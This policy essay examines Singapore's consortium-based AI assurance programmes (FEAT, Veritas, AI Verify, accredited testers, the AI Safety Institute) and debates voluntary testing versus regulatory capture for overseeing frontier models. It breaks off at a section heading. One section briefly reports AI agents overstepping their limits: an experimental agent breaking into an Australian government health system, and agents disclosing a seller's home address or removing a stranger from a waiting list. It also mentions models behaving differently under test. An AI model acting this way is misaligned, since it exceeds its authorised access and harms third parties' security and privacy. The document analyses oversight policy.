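# Singapore's consortium approach to AI assurance as a model for overseeing frontier AI

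## Singapore's programmes and the question about frontier models

Under Singapore's consortium approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI), a public body convenes companies and writes principles, test methods and software with them. Companies adopt the results voluntarily at first. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, began in 2018 with a set of principles for financial firms. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for telecoms, media and the digital economy, later extended the approach to the rest of the economy, chiefly through a testing toolkit called AI Verify. Most of this work is AI assurance, which means testing, auditing or certifying an AI system to give others justified confidence in how it behaves.

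The programmes developed around business software, at first systems that help financial firms make decisions about their customers, and more recently chatbots and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, are harder to oversee. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and governments are now debating what to require of those companies. Singapore can offer these governments eight years of experience, most of it with firms that use AI and much less with the firms that make the most powerful models.

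### Who answers for a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot for questions about accounts and mortgages. The bank pays a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use a frontier model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the bank's own documents and customer records, and decides which questions should go to staff instead. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the bank, which uses the model in a service, is the deployer.

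If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee for repaying a mortgage early, the customer can't tell whether the cause is an out-of-date document, a badly written instruction or a weakness in the model. The customer would complain to the bank, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) would also hold the bank responsible. Guidelines that MAS issued in October 2026 make financial firms accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that other companies develop, operate or provide (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

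To catch such mistakes before launch, the bank can hire a third-party tester, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the deployer. The tester might ask the chatbot several hundred questions with known answers, try to get it to reveal another customer's balance, and report how often it failed. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised a trial of this sort of testing in 2025. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the trial's rules, which required an outside tester and an application that was live or on its way to going live. The tester had to examine the whole application as well as the model inside it. The Foundation reasoned that a working application connects the model to existing data, processes and systems, any of which can fail, and that the acceptable error rate depends on the setting. A healthcare application can tolerate far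 fewer invented answers than an internal staff helpdesk.

A test like this reveals much about the chatbot but little about the model. Questions about mortgages will not show whether the same model could help a stranger break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Buying access to a model also does not normally entitle a bank to inspect how the developer trained it. The developer can investigate these things, and so can an outside body if the developer gives it access, ideally before the model's release (pre-deployment access). A mistake in the bank's instructions affects the bank's customers, but a dangerous ability in the model is present in every product that uses it and may do harm before any product exists.

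The bank is responsible for the service, the tester for the soundness of its report, and the developer for the model. Singapore's programmes cover the bank and the tester in more detail than the developer.

### Four institutions and their powers

MAS has the strongest legal powers of the bodies involved, but only over finance. The National Archives of Singapore's *Monetary Authority of Singapore* lists its functions, which range from monetary policy to supervision of the whole financial sector. MAS can make binding rules. Its monograph *Tenets of Effective Regulation* defines regulation as the creation and application of legally enforceable rules through legislation, regulations, directions and notices, and supervision as monitoring how soundly a firm is run. Supervisory guidelines are weaker than rules because they set out expectations that MAS uses in judging a firm. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences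 of regulatory breach*, a law firm's guide to the rules on cloud outsourcing, explains that contravening a guideline is not a criminal offence and brings no civil penalty, although a firm's record of observing guidelines may affect how risky MAS considers it. The AI document of October 2026 is a set of such guidelines. A bank still has good reason to follow it, because MAS supervises the bank. MAS has no such authority over the company that trained the bank's model, unless that company also runs a financial business.

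IMDA comes under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), whose minister is Josephine Teo. It licenses telecoms operators and broadcasters, but its AI programme consists of advice, free tools and partnerships, which companies can ignore without breaking any rule. IMDA's influence comes from its money and its ability to bring companies together.

Many of those companies meet through the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA wholly owns it, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation*, and its stated mission is to build a community around AI testing tools and standards, offer a neutral platform for sharing ideas, and promote testing. Seven premier members set its strategic direction and the development plan for AI Verify. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* lists them as Aicadium, Google, IBM, IMDA itself, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Google, which develops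 frontier models, therefore also helps steer a public testing project. Supporters of the approach see this as a strength, while critics see it as a danger.

Since 2026 the Foundation has also accredited testers, formally recognising that they are competent to carry out particular kinds of test. When Teo announced the scheme in May, the Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026) explained that companies looking for an outside tester had no clear definition of a competent one. The Foundation assesses each applicant's technical ability, operations and finances, and accreditation lasts a year. It accredited its first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. In AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cautioned that accreditation covers specific skills and does not qualify a firm to test every type of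 AI system. The Foundation can refuse to accredit a tester, but it has no power to make developers or deployers hire one.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is the body closest to frontier models. An AI safety institute is a state-backed organisation that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Singapore gave this role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre works on trust technologies generally and has a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which began in October 2022, according to its *About Us* page. The grant therefore predates the institute and pays for more than AI safety.

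The institute, in partnership with IMDA, leads Singapore's work on evaluating and testing AI. Some of that work concerns models directly. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) describes an exercise in which Singapore and Japan worked with other members of an international network of AI safety institutes to test whether the guardrails of large language models work in languages other than English. The exercise covered ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and five categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. The institute does research and testing but issues no licences, and it depends on developers' cooperation for access to anything they have not released.

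### A timeline, 2018 to 2026

The finance programmes came first, and their pattern of principles followed by toolkits reappeared in IMDA's work.

- 12 November 2018: MAS releases the FEAT principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, as recorded in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018).
- 2019 to 2023: Veritas, a consortium that MAS leads, turns FEAT into assessment methods and an open-source toolkit.
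- 2022: IMDA launches AI Verify, a framework and toolkit with which companies can test their AI systems and show others the results.
- 7 June 2023: Teo announces the AI Verify Foundation, with more than 60 general members, among them the bank DBS, Meta and Singapore Airlines, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).
- May 2024: The Foundation and IMDA release Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models and the applications that use them.
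- February 2025: The Foundation and IMDA start the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which pairs companies that have deployed generative AI with specialist testers.
- January 2026: IMDA publishes a governance framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence.
- October 2026: MAS issues its AI risk guidelines on the 7th, and on the 14th IMDA announces a testing guide for agents, the first accredited testers and a security taskforce.

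The January 2026 framework was the latest of Singapore's model governance frameworks, where "model" means a pattern to copy. They offer voluntary guidance. The first, released on 23 January 2019, covered how to assign responsibility for an AI system, how far to involve people in its decisions, and how to explain the system to those affected. A second edition followed in 2020, with a self-assessment guide and more examples from companies. The 2024 framework covered generative AI and shifted some attention from deployers to developers. Its nine headings include incident reporting, security, and third-party testing and assurance. The 2026 framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to keep identifiable people accountable for its actions.

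A later finance consortium, MindForge, wrote a handbook on managing AI risk to accompany the MAS guidelines, according to the law firm Linklaters. In both finance and the wider economy, then, the government and companies wrote much of the practical material years before anyone discussed making any of it compulsory.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

During 2026, AI agents that their developers were still testing got into other organisations' computer systems. An OpenAI agent hacked into Australia's national healthcare database, which *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026) called the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Members of Singapore's Parliament asked whether the same could happen in Singapore. Teo answered that no government agency had so far received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised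 agent. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, told them on 7 October that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them.

A week later, Ng gave three examples when introducing the new testing guide. In one, apparently the same incident, an experimental agent had accessed non-public information in an Australian government system. In another, an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. In the third, an agent handling an online sale gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Careful testing of the finished product might well have caught the problem with the sales agent. A scheme that tests products for deployers seems less likely to have helped in Australia, where the agent was still an experiment and only its developer could have tested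 or restrained it.

Ministers had begun discussing stronger measures before that exchange in Parliament. In September, Teo suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with layers of safeguards and standards (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). At the time, some industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, were calling for slower development of new models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*). By early October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. At a leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents, so that countries and companies could learn from one another's failures (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international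 AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*).

Meanwhile Singapore continued to make agreements with developers. IMDA and Microsoft announced a partnership on frontier AI safety in June. On 14 October Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with MDDI. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that the company pledged technical exchanges with the government to evaluate its models. The agreement also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). These deals bring the government into direct contact with the developer, which testing a bank's chatbot never does. However, a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions, and a pledge to hold technical exchanges is weaker than a right to examine a model before its release.

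### Three views of the record

Some people argue that governments should write AI tests with industry, because companies have the systems, the data and much of the expertise that good tests need. Critics of voluntary consortia argue that they invite regulatory capture, in which regulation favours the industry over the public, and cannot compel developers who decline to take part. Others argue that cooperation should come first, while the methods are immature, and that binding duties should follow once regulators know what to require.

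They disagree on six points. The first two are whether the tests that Singapore's consortia produced are any good, and whether companies use them and change anything as a result. The third is who controls the tests, since member companies help to set the standards and testers' clients pay for the work. The fourth is how much a regulator can require of a bank and how much of a developer abroad. The fifth is whether methods designed for applications fit the risks of frontier models. The sixth is whether frontier developers would give outside testers enough access without a law requiring it.

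## The case for writing tests together with industry

Supporters of Singapore's approach have rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Its parts lie scattered through ministers' speeches, announcements by MAS and IMDA, and statements from companies that took part. Put together, they come to five premises:

1. Firms know their AI systems, and the ways people use them, better than regulators do.
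2. Nobody can check whether a firm follows a principle such as fairness until someone turns the principle into a test.
3. Firms adopt methods that they helped to write.
4. A public body can revise a voluntary tool faster than a legislature can amend a statute.
5. A small state that hosts global firms gains more by convening them than by commanding them.

If all five premises hold, a government that wants good tests in wide use should write them with the firms and keep them voluntary, at least at first. The premise about small states applies to Singapore but not to the United States or the European Union, so the case for copying the approach there depends on the other four.

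### What firms know that regulators do not

A bank that uses an AI model to score loan applicants, for example, knows which customer records the model uses, how often loan officers overrule the score, and which borrowers later failed to repay. A regulator writing a test alone might check the accuracy of the scores and overlook the officers' decisions to overrule them, which could add bias or remove it.

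Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, said that the government could not do the work alone because companies and researchers have rich expertise. IMDA gave a more specific reason at the same event, in a release carried by Microsoft's Singapore News Center (2023). It said that methods for testing AI were still immature and that it needed to "crowd in" the best expertise to develop them. The companies it had consulted on AI Verify included Google, Meta, Microsoft, the banks DBS and Standard Chartered, and X0PA, a start-up that sells hiring software.

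Two years later Teo (2025), in *Minister Josephine Teo Panel Discussion at AI Action Summit*, said that the private sector "knows a lot more" about which uses of AI the market will accept. That alone does not justify writing tests with industry, because knowing what customers will buy does not make a company good at finding out how its product could hurt them. A company that does find a weakness may also have a commercial reason to keep quiet.

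An episode from outside AI is better evidence that regulators learn from working with firms. In *Singapore FinTech*, a speech he gave as head of MAS, Menon (2018) described an attempt by MAS and a group of local and foreign banks to design a shared service for verifying corporate customers. They made good progress in reconciling the banks' different procedures, then found that the service would cost the banks more than it saved them, and MAS paused the project. MAS could hardly have worked out those figures without the banks, and it learned them before imposing any requirements. But firms are much more willing to tell a regulator about their costs than about their products' faults.

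### From a principle to a test

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two neighbourhoods apply for loans, and 800 from the first and 600 from the second would repay. If a bank lent to exactly those people, its approval rates would be 80 and 60 per cent. A test that compares approval rates among all applicants would show a gap of 20 percentage points, while a test that compares them only among people who would repay would show no gap, because the bank approves all of those people. An instruction to be fair does not specify which test the bank should run.

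MAS intended Veritas to fill this gap by giving financial firms a verifiable way to build the FEAT principles into their systems, according to its *Monetary Authority of Singapore partners financial industry to create framework*. Two consortium members, United Overseas Bank and the AI company Element AI, took on the fairness metrics for credit scoring, according to Gradient Institute's *MAS to create 'fairness metrics' for AI, analytics adoption in financial services*. Under the fuller fairness method in MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022), each firm defines the fairness objectives of its own system and then looks for unintended bias.

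IMDA ran into the same difficulty with AI Verify, which covers eleven principles. In 2023 AI Verify had technical tests, which measure how a model behaves, for only three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight, including safety and accountability, it relied on process checks, in which a company records the steps it has taken.

Few critics would deny that someone has to do this work, but that does not settle who should do it. The loan example suggests a division of labour. The bank has the repayment records needed for the second calculation, but it has no special authority on whether equal approval rates matter more than equal treatment of reliable borrowers. That question concerns applicants at least as much as lenders.

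### Why firms might use what they helped to write

When HSBC (2019) joined the Veritas consortium, its executives gave practical reasons. Andy Maguire, the global chief operating officer, said the bank could experiment in Singapore and take the common principles to its other markets. Rakshit Kapoor, the chief data officer, expected the work to increase the bank's contact with regulators around the world and add to its know-how and intellectual property. A bank whose own staff have worked on a method, and which hopes to reuse it abroad, has reasons to apply it that it would not have for a regulator's checklist.

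Technology companies made similar promises about AI Verify. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, IBM pledged to support the framework in its own AI governance platform. In AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, the software company Amdocs went further, saying it planned to build the toolkit into its services and offer them in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the United States. BGA, a government-relations consultancy, welcomed the chance for companies to shape how testing and regulation develop. Supporters see this as letting companies help write the tests and rules, while critics think it invites regulatory capture.

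All of these companies were describing intentions, and a company that joins a government project has good reason to praise it. X0PA's experience comes closer to a test of the premise. According to *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (Teo, 2024), X0PA tried AI Verify early and later used it to check the fairness of its software, which helps employers choose among job applicants. But X0PA is only one start-up, in a business where accusations of bias can drive customers away. Companies that volunteer to help write tests may also be those that would have tested their systems anyway, in which case helping to write them would explain little of their later behaviour.

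### Revising a tool and amending a law

Menon called the FEAT principles a "living document" on the day he released them, and expected continual updates. In *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), MAS similarly undertook to update the MindForge consortium's handbook periodically, as the industry's use of AI matures and to reflect MAS's own expectations. IMDA designed AI Verify so that outsiders could add tests as plug-ins, and it has extended its guidance as the technology changed. AsiaOne reported IMDA's testing guide for agents nine months after IMDA had published its governance framework for them.

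Legislating in haste carries its own risks, on this view. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, warned that a badly targeted rule could slow innovation and also give citizens a "false promise" of protection. She thought it more pragmatic to start with imperfect testing tools, acknowledge their shortcomings and keep improving them.

The American version of the argument puts more weight on the failings of legislatures. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from the Washington think tank AEI, describes a Congress and agencies that cannot keep up with technology, and soft law, meaning informal guidance and collaborative standards without legal force, that makes up for this. This argument fits Singapore less well. In the same remarks, Teo described a law, introduced the year before, that obliges online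 services to remove harmful images once notified, and said the government wants to move very quickly when it is clear what to do.

Joint drafting has not always been quick. MAS released the FEAT principles in November 2018, and the consortium published assessment methods for all four in February 2022, about three and a quarter years later. The European Union's AI Act took about as long to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. Voluntary tools have a clearer advantage after publication, because they can be corrected without a parliamentary vote.

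### What a small state gains by convening

After meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon in October 2026, K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said the companies have the technology, the platforms and the resources, and "countries have to work with them" (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026). He wanted them to tell governments immediately when something went wrong, a duty Singapore would struggle to impose alone. A developer could withhold its models from a market of about six million people and lose little, while the local firms that rely on those models would suffer more.

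Singapore cannot outspend the largest investors in AI, as Teo (2026) acknowledged in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, but it can offer a trusted place to deploy AI and test it in a complex city. In Lee (2026), *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, Tan Kiat How compared this with Singapore's rise as a financial centre. He said the country had no large domestic market, but companies and investors from elsewhere could operate there with confidence. Koh reported that Anthropic announced its memorandum with the government at the opening of its Singapore office, which fits this strategy.

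MAS is working with Ant International, Mastercard and Visa, which run separate payment networks, on common ways to identify and trust AI agents that buy things for people. A host is useful here because each company would have reason to distrust a scheme that one of the others had designed. Singapore also tries to spread its methods through international standards bodies, which give small countries a say that the size of their markets would not. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's intervention at the Global Dialogue*, Teo mentioned work with two of them, ISO and IEC, to standardise testing methods.

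However, MAS supervises the banks it invites, so a bank may hesitate to decline. IMDA has no such leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers can also write common specifications elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the initial members of the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026 to standardise how organisations show that their AI systems meet a specification.

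### The scholarly argument for new governance

Legal scholars have made a broader argument for collaboration that does not depend on a country's size. *The Renew Deal* (Lobel, 2004) describes a shift in American legal thought from the New Deal model, in which agencies issue rules and punish violators, to "governance", in which government, industry and society share responsibility for reaching public goals. Writers on this "new governance" reason that useful knowledge is scattered among the people who do the work, and that conditions change too fast for detailed rules written in advance. They conclude that the state should set broad aims, let firms try different ways of meeting them, compare the results and revise the aims. Singapore's finance programmes roughly follow this approach, with FEAT supplying the aims and Veritas the trials.

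Under co-regulation, the state keeps more of its power in reserve. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the law punishes breaches of the approved version. The rules draw on the firm's knowledge and also bind it. MAS comes fairly close to this, because it takes its guidelines into account when it judges the firms it supervises. AI Verify has joint drafting but no enforcement, so this literature supports it much less strongly.

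### Could a state hire the experts instead?

Britain instead built expertise inside government. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million, and recruited researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute writes its own tests and runs them on the most advanced models. If a government can hire people who have built such models, the argument that firms know more is much weaker, and the companies being tested have less influence over what the tests cover.

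Teo accepts part of this. In her speech to the scientific exchange, she said that governments must keep building their own technical expertise. Without it, she said, "we are sunk", because officials could not even judge whether the risks they were taking were acceptable.

Singapore's best reply is that testing needs to cover deployed applications as well as models. The AI Verify Foundation called work on model safety necessary but not sufficient, and argued that most testing had concentrated on models when the reliability of whole applications needed attention. In *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025), the foundation's executive director, Shameek Kundu, said the stakes are much higher once generative AI moves from chatbots and personal productivity to real-life uses. Teo gave the example of an application that offers medical advice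 in Malay, built on a model that performs well in English. A government specialist could measure the model's Malay but would not know which patient records the application retrieves, which local names for medicines patients confuse, or when a nurse takes over. The hospital knows all of that, and a tester needs it to decide what counts as a dangerous answer.

This reply is convincing for the hospital but much less so for the company that trained the model. A specialist can test whether a model helps people break into computer networks without knowing anything about hospitals. The specialist lacks access to unreleased versions and to the developer's training records, and hiring more specialists will not provide it. Britain has also turned to agreements with companies. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, reported that Microsoft had signed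 agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart similar to its memorandum with IMDA. A developer's private knowledge is a reason for it to open its models to testers, but it does not follow that the developer should help write the tests. A government with its own experts can ask for access and write the tests itself.

### What the record would have to show

The case for writing tests with industry depends on Singapore's consortia having produced tests that a competent government team probably would not have written alone, such as a check that relies on a bank's knowledge of how its loan officers use a score. The tests must also be able to give a member company a bad result. A method that lets every firm choose its own objective and then pass would technically meet this second requirement but defeat its purpose.

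If companies that helped draft the tests ran them, found faults and changed their systems more often than similar companies that had no part in the drafting, that would be much stronger evidence of adoption than a long membership list. The tests should be revised after failures as well as when technology changes. If an agent passes a test and later causes harm, IMDA or MAS should revise the test within months and be able to show what they changed.

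Evidence that bringing companies together works for frontier models would have to be a company such as OpenAI or Google doing something through Singapore's programmes that it would not otherwise have done, for example letting outside testers examine an unreleased model and accepting a result that delayed its launch.

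## The case against relying on voluntary consortia

Critics of voluntary consortia warn of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the standards they help write. They also warn of weak enforcement, since even a good standard changes little if companies can fail or ignore it without consequence. People often conflate these problems, but a consortium can have either one without the other. Banks and their regulator might agree on a demanding fairness test that most banks never run, or on an easy one that every bank runs each year and passes.

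Outsiders who help write the tests can counter industry capture, but companies will heed the tests only if failing them has consequences. Penalties could make matters worse if industry has captured the standard, because the law would then punish companies that departed from the industry's preferred test.

### Bought regulation and shared assumptions

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He rejected the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Only the state can tax, forbid and compel, and a company profits if the state uses those powers on its behalf. According to Stigler, industries want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on rival products and help in fixing prices. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics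 Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to the roads. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight farther and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. For the smaller trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states.

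Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", and according to a retrospective in ProMarket, its most famous line overclaims. Stigler's theory fits a voluntary consortium awkwardly, because neither AI Verify nor Veritas can keep a competitor out of a market. Companies could use their methods to exclude competitors only if the government made those methods compulsory. Large firms might then favour tests that small ones could not afford.

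Opponents of AI legislation emphasize the risk of regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture, because AI changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator would have to deal with other interests threatened by AI, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Defenders of consortia can therefore reply that legislation does not prevent capture.

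Later definitions of capture apply more directly to consortia. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, companies can capture policy by obtaining weak rules or none at all. In a consortium, they might obtain an easy test, or use a voluntary test to argue that a law is unnecessary.

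Capture can also happen without lobbying or favours. The legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture in finance, where regulators came to identify with the industry they supervised. Shared backgrounds, personal ties and admiration for successful people can all cause this. Information capture occurs when officials depend on an industry for their knowledge of it, or receive more material than they can assess. Both are hard for a consortium to avoid, because it puts officials and company staff together for years and relies on what the companies know. A well-meaning engineer may propose tests for the faults her company already knows how to find.

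### How AI companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts about American AI policy in early 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff at think tanks in the United States, the European Union and Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Four of the channels they described are relevant to a testing consortium.

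- **Agenda-setting** came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies steer officials towards certain risks and offer their own practices as the default standard.
- **Dependence on firms' information** came up in nine, under the heading of information management. Companies withhold details such as the contents of their training data, and publicise flattering examples.
- **Staff movement** divided the experts. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected companies to compete for the officials who wrote the first AI rules.
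- **Funding** takes several forms. Ten interviews mentioned influence over academics, who often need companies' money and computing power, and four mentioned donations and gifts to politicians.

The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared debating them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert at a British think tank warned that technical framing can exclude groups with a stake in what is really a political question. This is a serious objection to consortia, because their main task is turning principles into tests. Once a working group starts comparing fairness metrics, a tenants' association may struggle to argue that the bank should not be scoring its members at all.

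A regulator could try to build up its own knowledge, but von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, identifies a drawback to each of the usual methods. Supervised trials of new products may favour the companies that take part. Borrowing staff from industry encourages a revolving door between regulator and industry, and advisory councils raise the question of who should sit on them. Von Knebel also notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more.

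Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American AI policy had already been captured. They worried more about weak rules than about excessive ones, and companies using AI policy to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews. The interviews are good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but not of how often they succeed.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled a longer list of 27 mechanisms of capture and counted 249 instances in 100 news articles. Efforts to shape public debate and knowledge were among the most frequent, along with violations and contentious readings of existing law. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues state that the study does not measure the extent of capture, and their count depends on what journalists choose to report.

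The European Union drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes frontier models, with industry participation. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. The code accompanied a binding law, the AI Act, so if their account is right, legal backing alone does not stop companies from weakening a standard they help write.

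Companies have a further advantage in a voluntary scheme because they can leave. If IMDA planned to publish the results of a test that several frontier models had failed, each developer could decline to take part in the next round, and IMDA would then know less than before. Officials who foresee this have a reason to propose an easier test, even if nobody asks them to.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

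Critics can point to the American chemical industry for evidence on weak enforcement. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices. They told companies to pursue aims such as continually reducing waste, but let each company set its own targets. Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

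King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, most of them large.

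They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would emit. If paint factories with 200 workers typically emitted 100 weighted units and one emitted 130, that factory scored worse than expected. They combined the factories' scores into a score for each firm and measured how it changed from year to year.

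Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This was a weaker test, because it could detect an effect only through firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

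The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox acknowledged that their models explained little of the variation between firms, and that members might have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

They explained the result by adverse selection, in which poor performers may join a programme to share its good name, and moral hazard, in which members may adopt the paperwork but skimp on the work. After an accident, a company can even point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. An earlier study of Responsible Care by the Australian law professor Neil Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had also found collective action problems, in which each company is tempted to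 leave the effort to others.

Some of Singapore's tools resemble these codes, including AI Verify's process checks and the fairness objectives that firms set for themselves under Veritas. More recently, Teo launched voluntary guidelines for chatbots in July 2026. They recommend an "info card", comparable to a medicine label, that tells users what a chatbot can do and how it handles their data. Google, Meta, DBS and others have indicated that they intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), but they could do so without publishing a card.

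An industry body ran Responsible Care, whereas public agencies convene Singapore's consortia, and MAS supervises the banks that take part in its own. The comparison is closer for frontier developers, because their participation in Singapore's programmes is voluntary. Their progress would also be harder to judge than that of the chemical companies. King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's failings because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not they were members. Outsiders have no comparable record of how frontier models behave before release, so they could not easily tell whether developers in a consortium were improving faster than the rest.

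### Criticism of Singapore's approach

In *Governing intelligence*, a largely sympathetic account, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) of Singapore Management University doubted whether voluntary guidance would give enough protection as AI spread. They thought the lack of strict rules raised questions about long-term accountability, particularly over misinformation and privacy, and suggested that a more enforceable structure could help.

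They also observed that IMDA is both a regulator and a development agency, and thought this dual role had probably helped Singapore's consensual style of rule-making. A critic could draw the opposite conclusion, since an agency responsible for promoting the digital economy has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it hopes to attract.

Allen and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that companies in Singapore may take voluntary guidance more seriously than they would elsewhere, because the government can legislate quickly. This limits how far other countries can copy it, since a country that adopted the consortia without the ability to legislate quickly would be copying only part of the system.

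At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Bloomberg Television's Haslinda Amin called Singapore "pretty relaxed" about AI regulation. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong replied that the country had an elaborate code of conduct and regulated with a very light touch, which kept it flexible. Manoj Harjani, who recounted the exchange in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), questioned whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines could cope with the serious risks of some AI applications. He argued that governance debates focus on unintended harm, such as bias, and neglect people who deliberately misuse or manipulate AI systems. He also noted that Singapore had avoided the debate about artificial superintelligence.

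Another criticism is that tests of a model's behaviour cannot provide as much assurance as governments expect. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, identifies this gap in seven cases from the European Union to India, including AI Verify and Singapore's framework for generative AI. Stronger enforcement would not solve this, because a developer could comply fully with a test that misses the danger. The paper proposes that testers use existing voluntary access to models before release to examine their internal workings as well as their behaviour. It does not call for new mandates in the near term.

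Most of these criticisms concern enforcement and scope. On capture, the case against Singapore still rests mainly on theory and on experience elsewhere.

### Giving the public a seat

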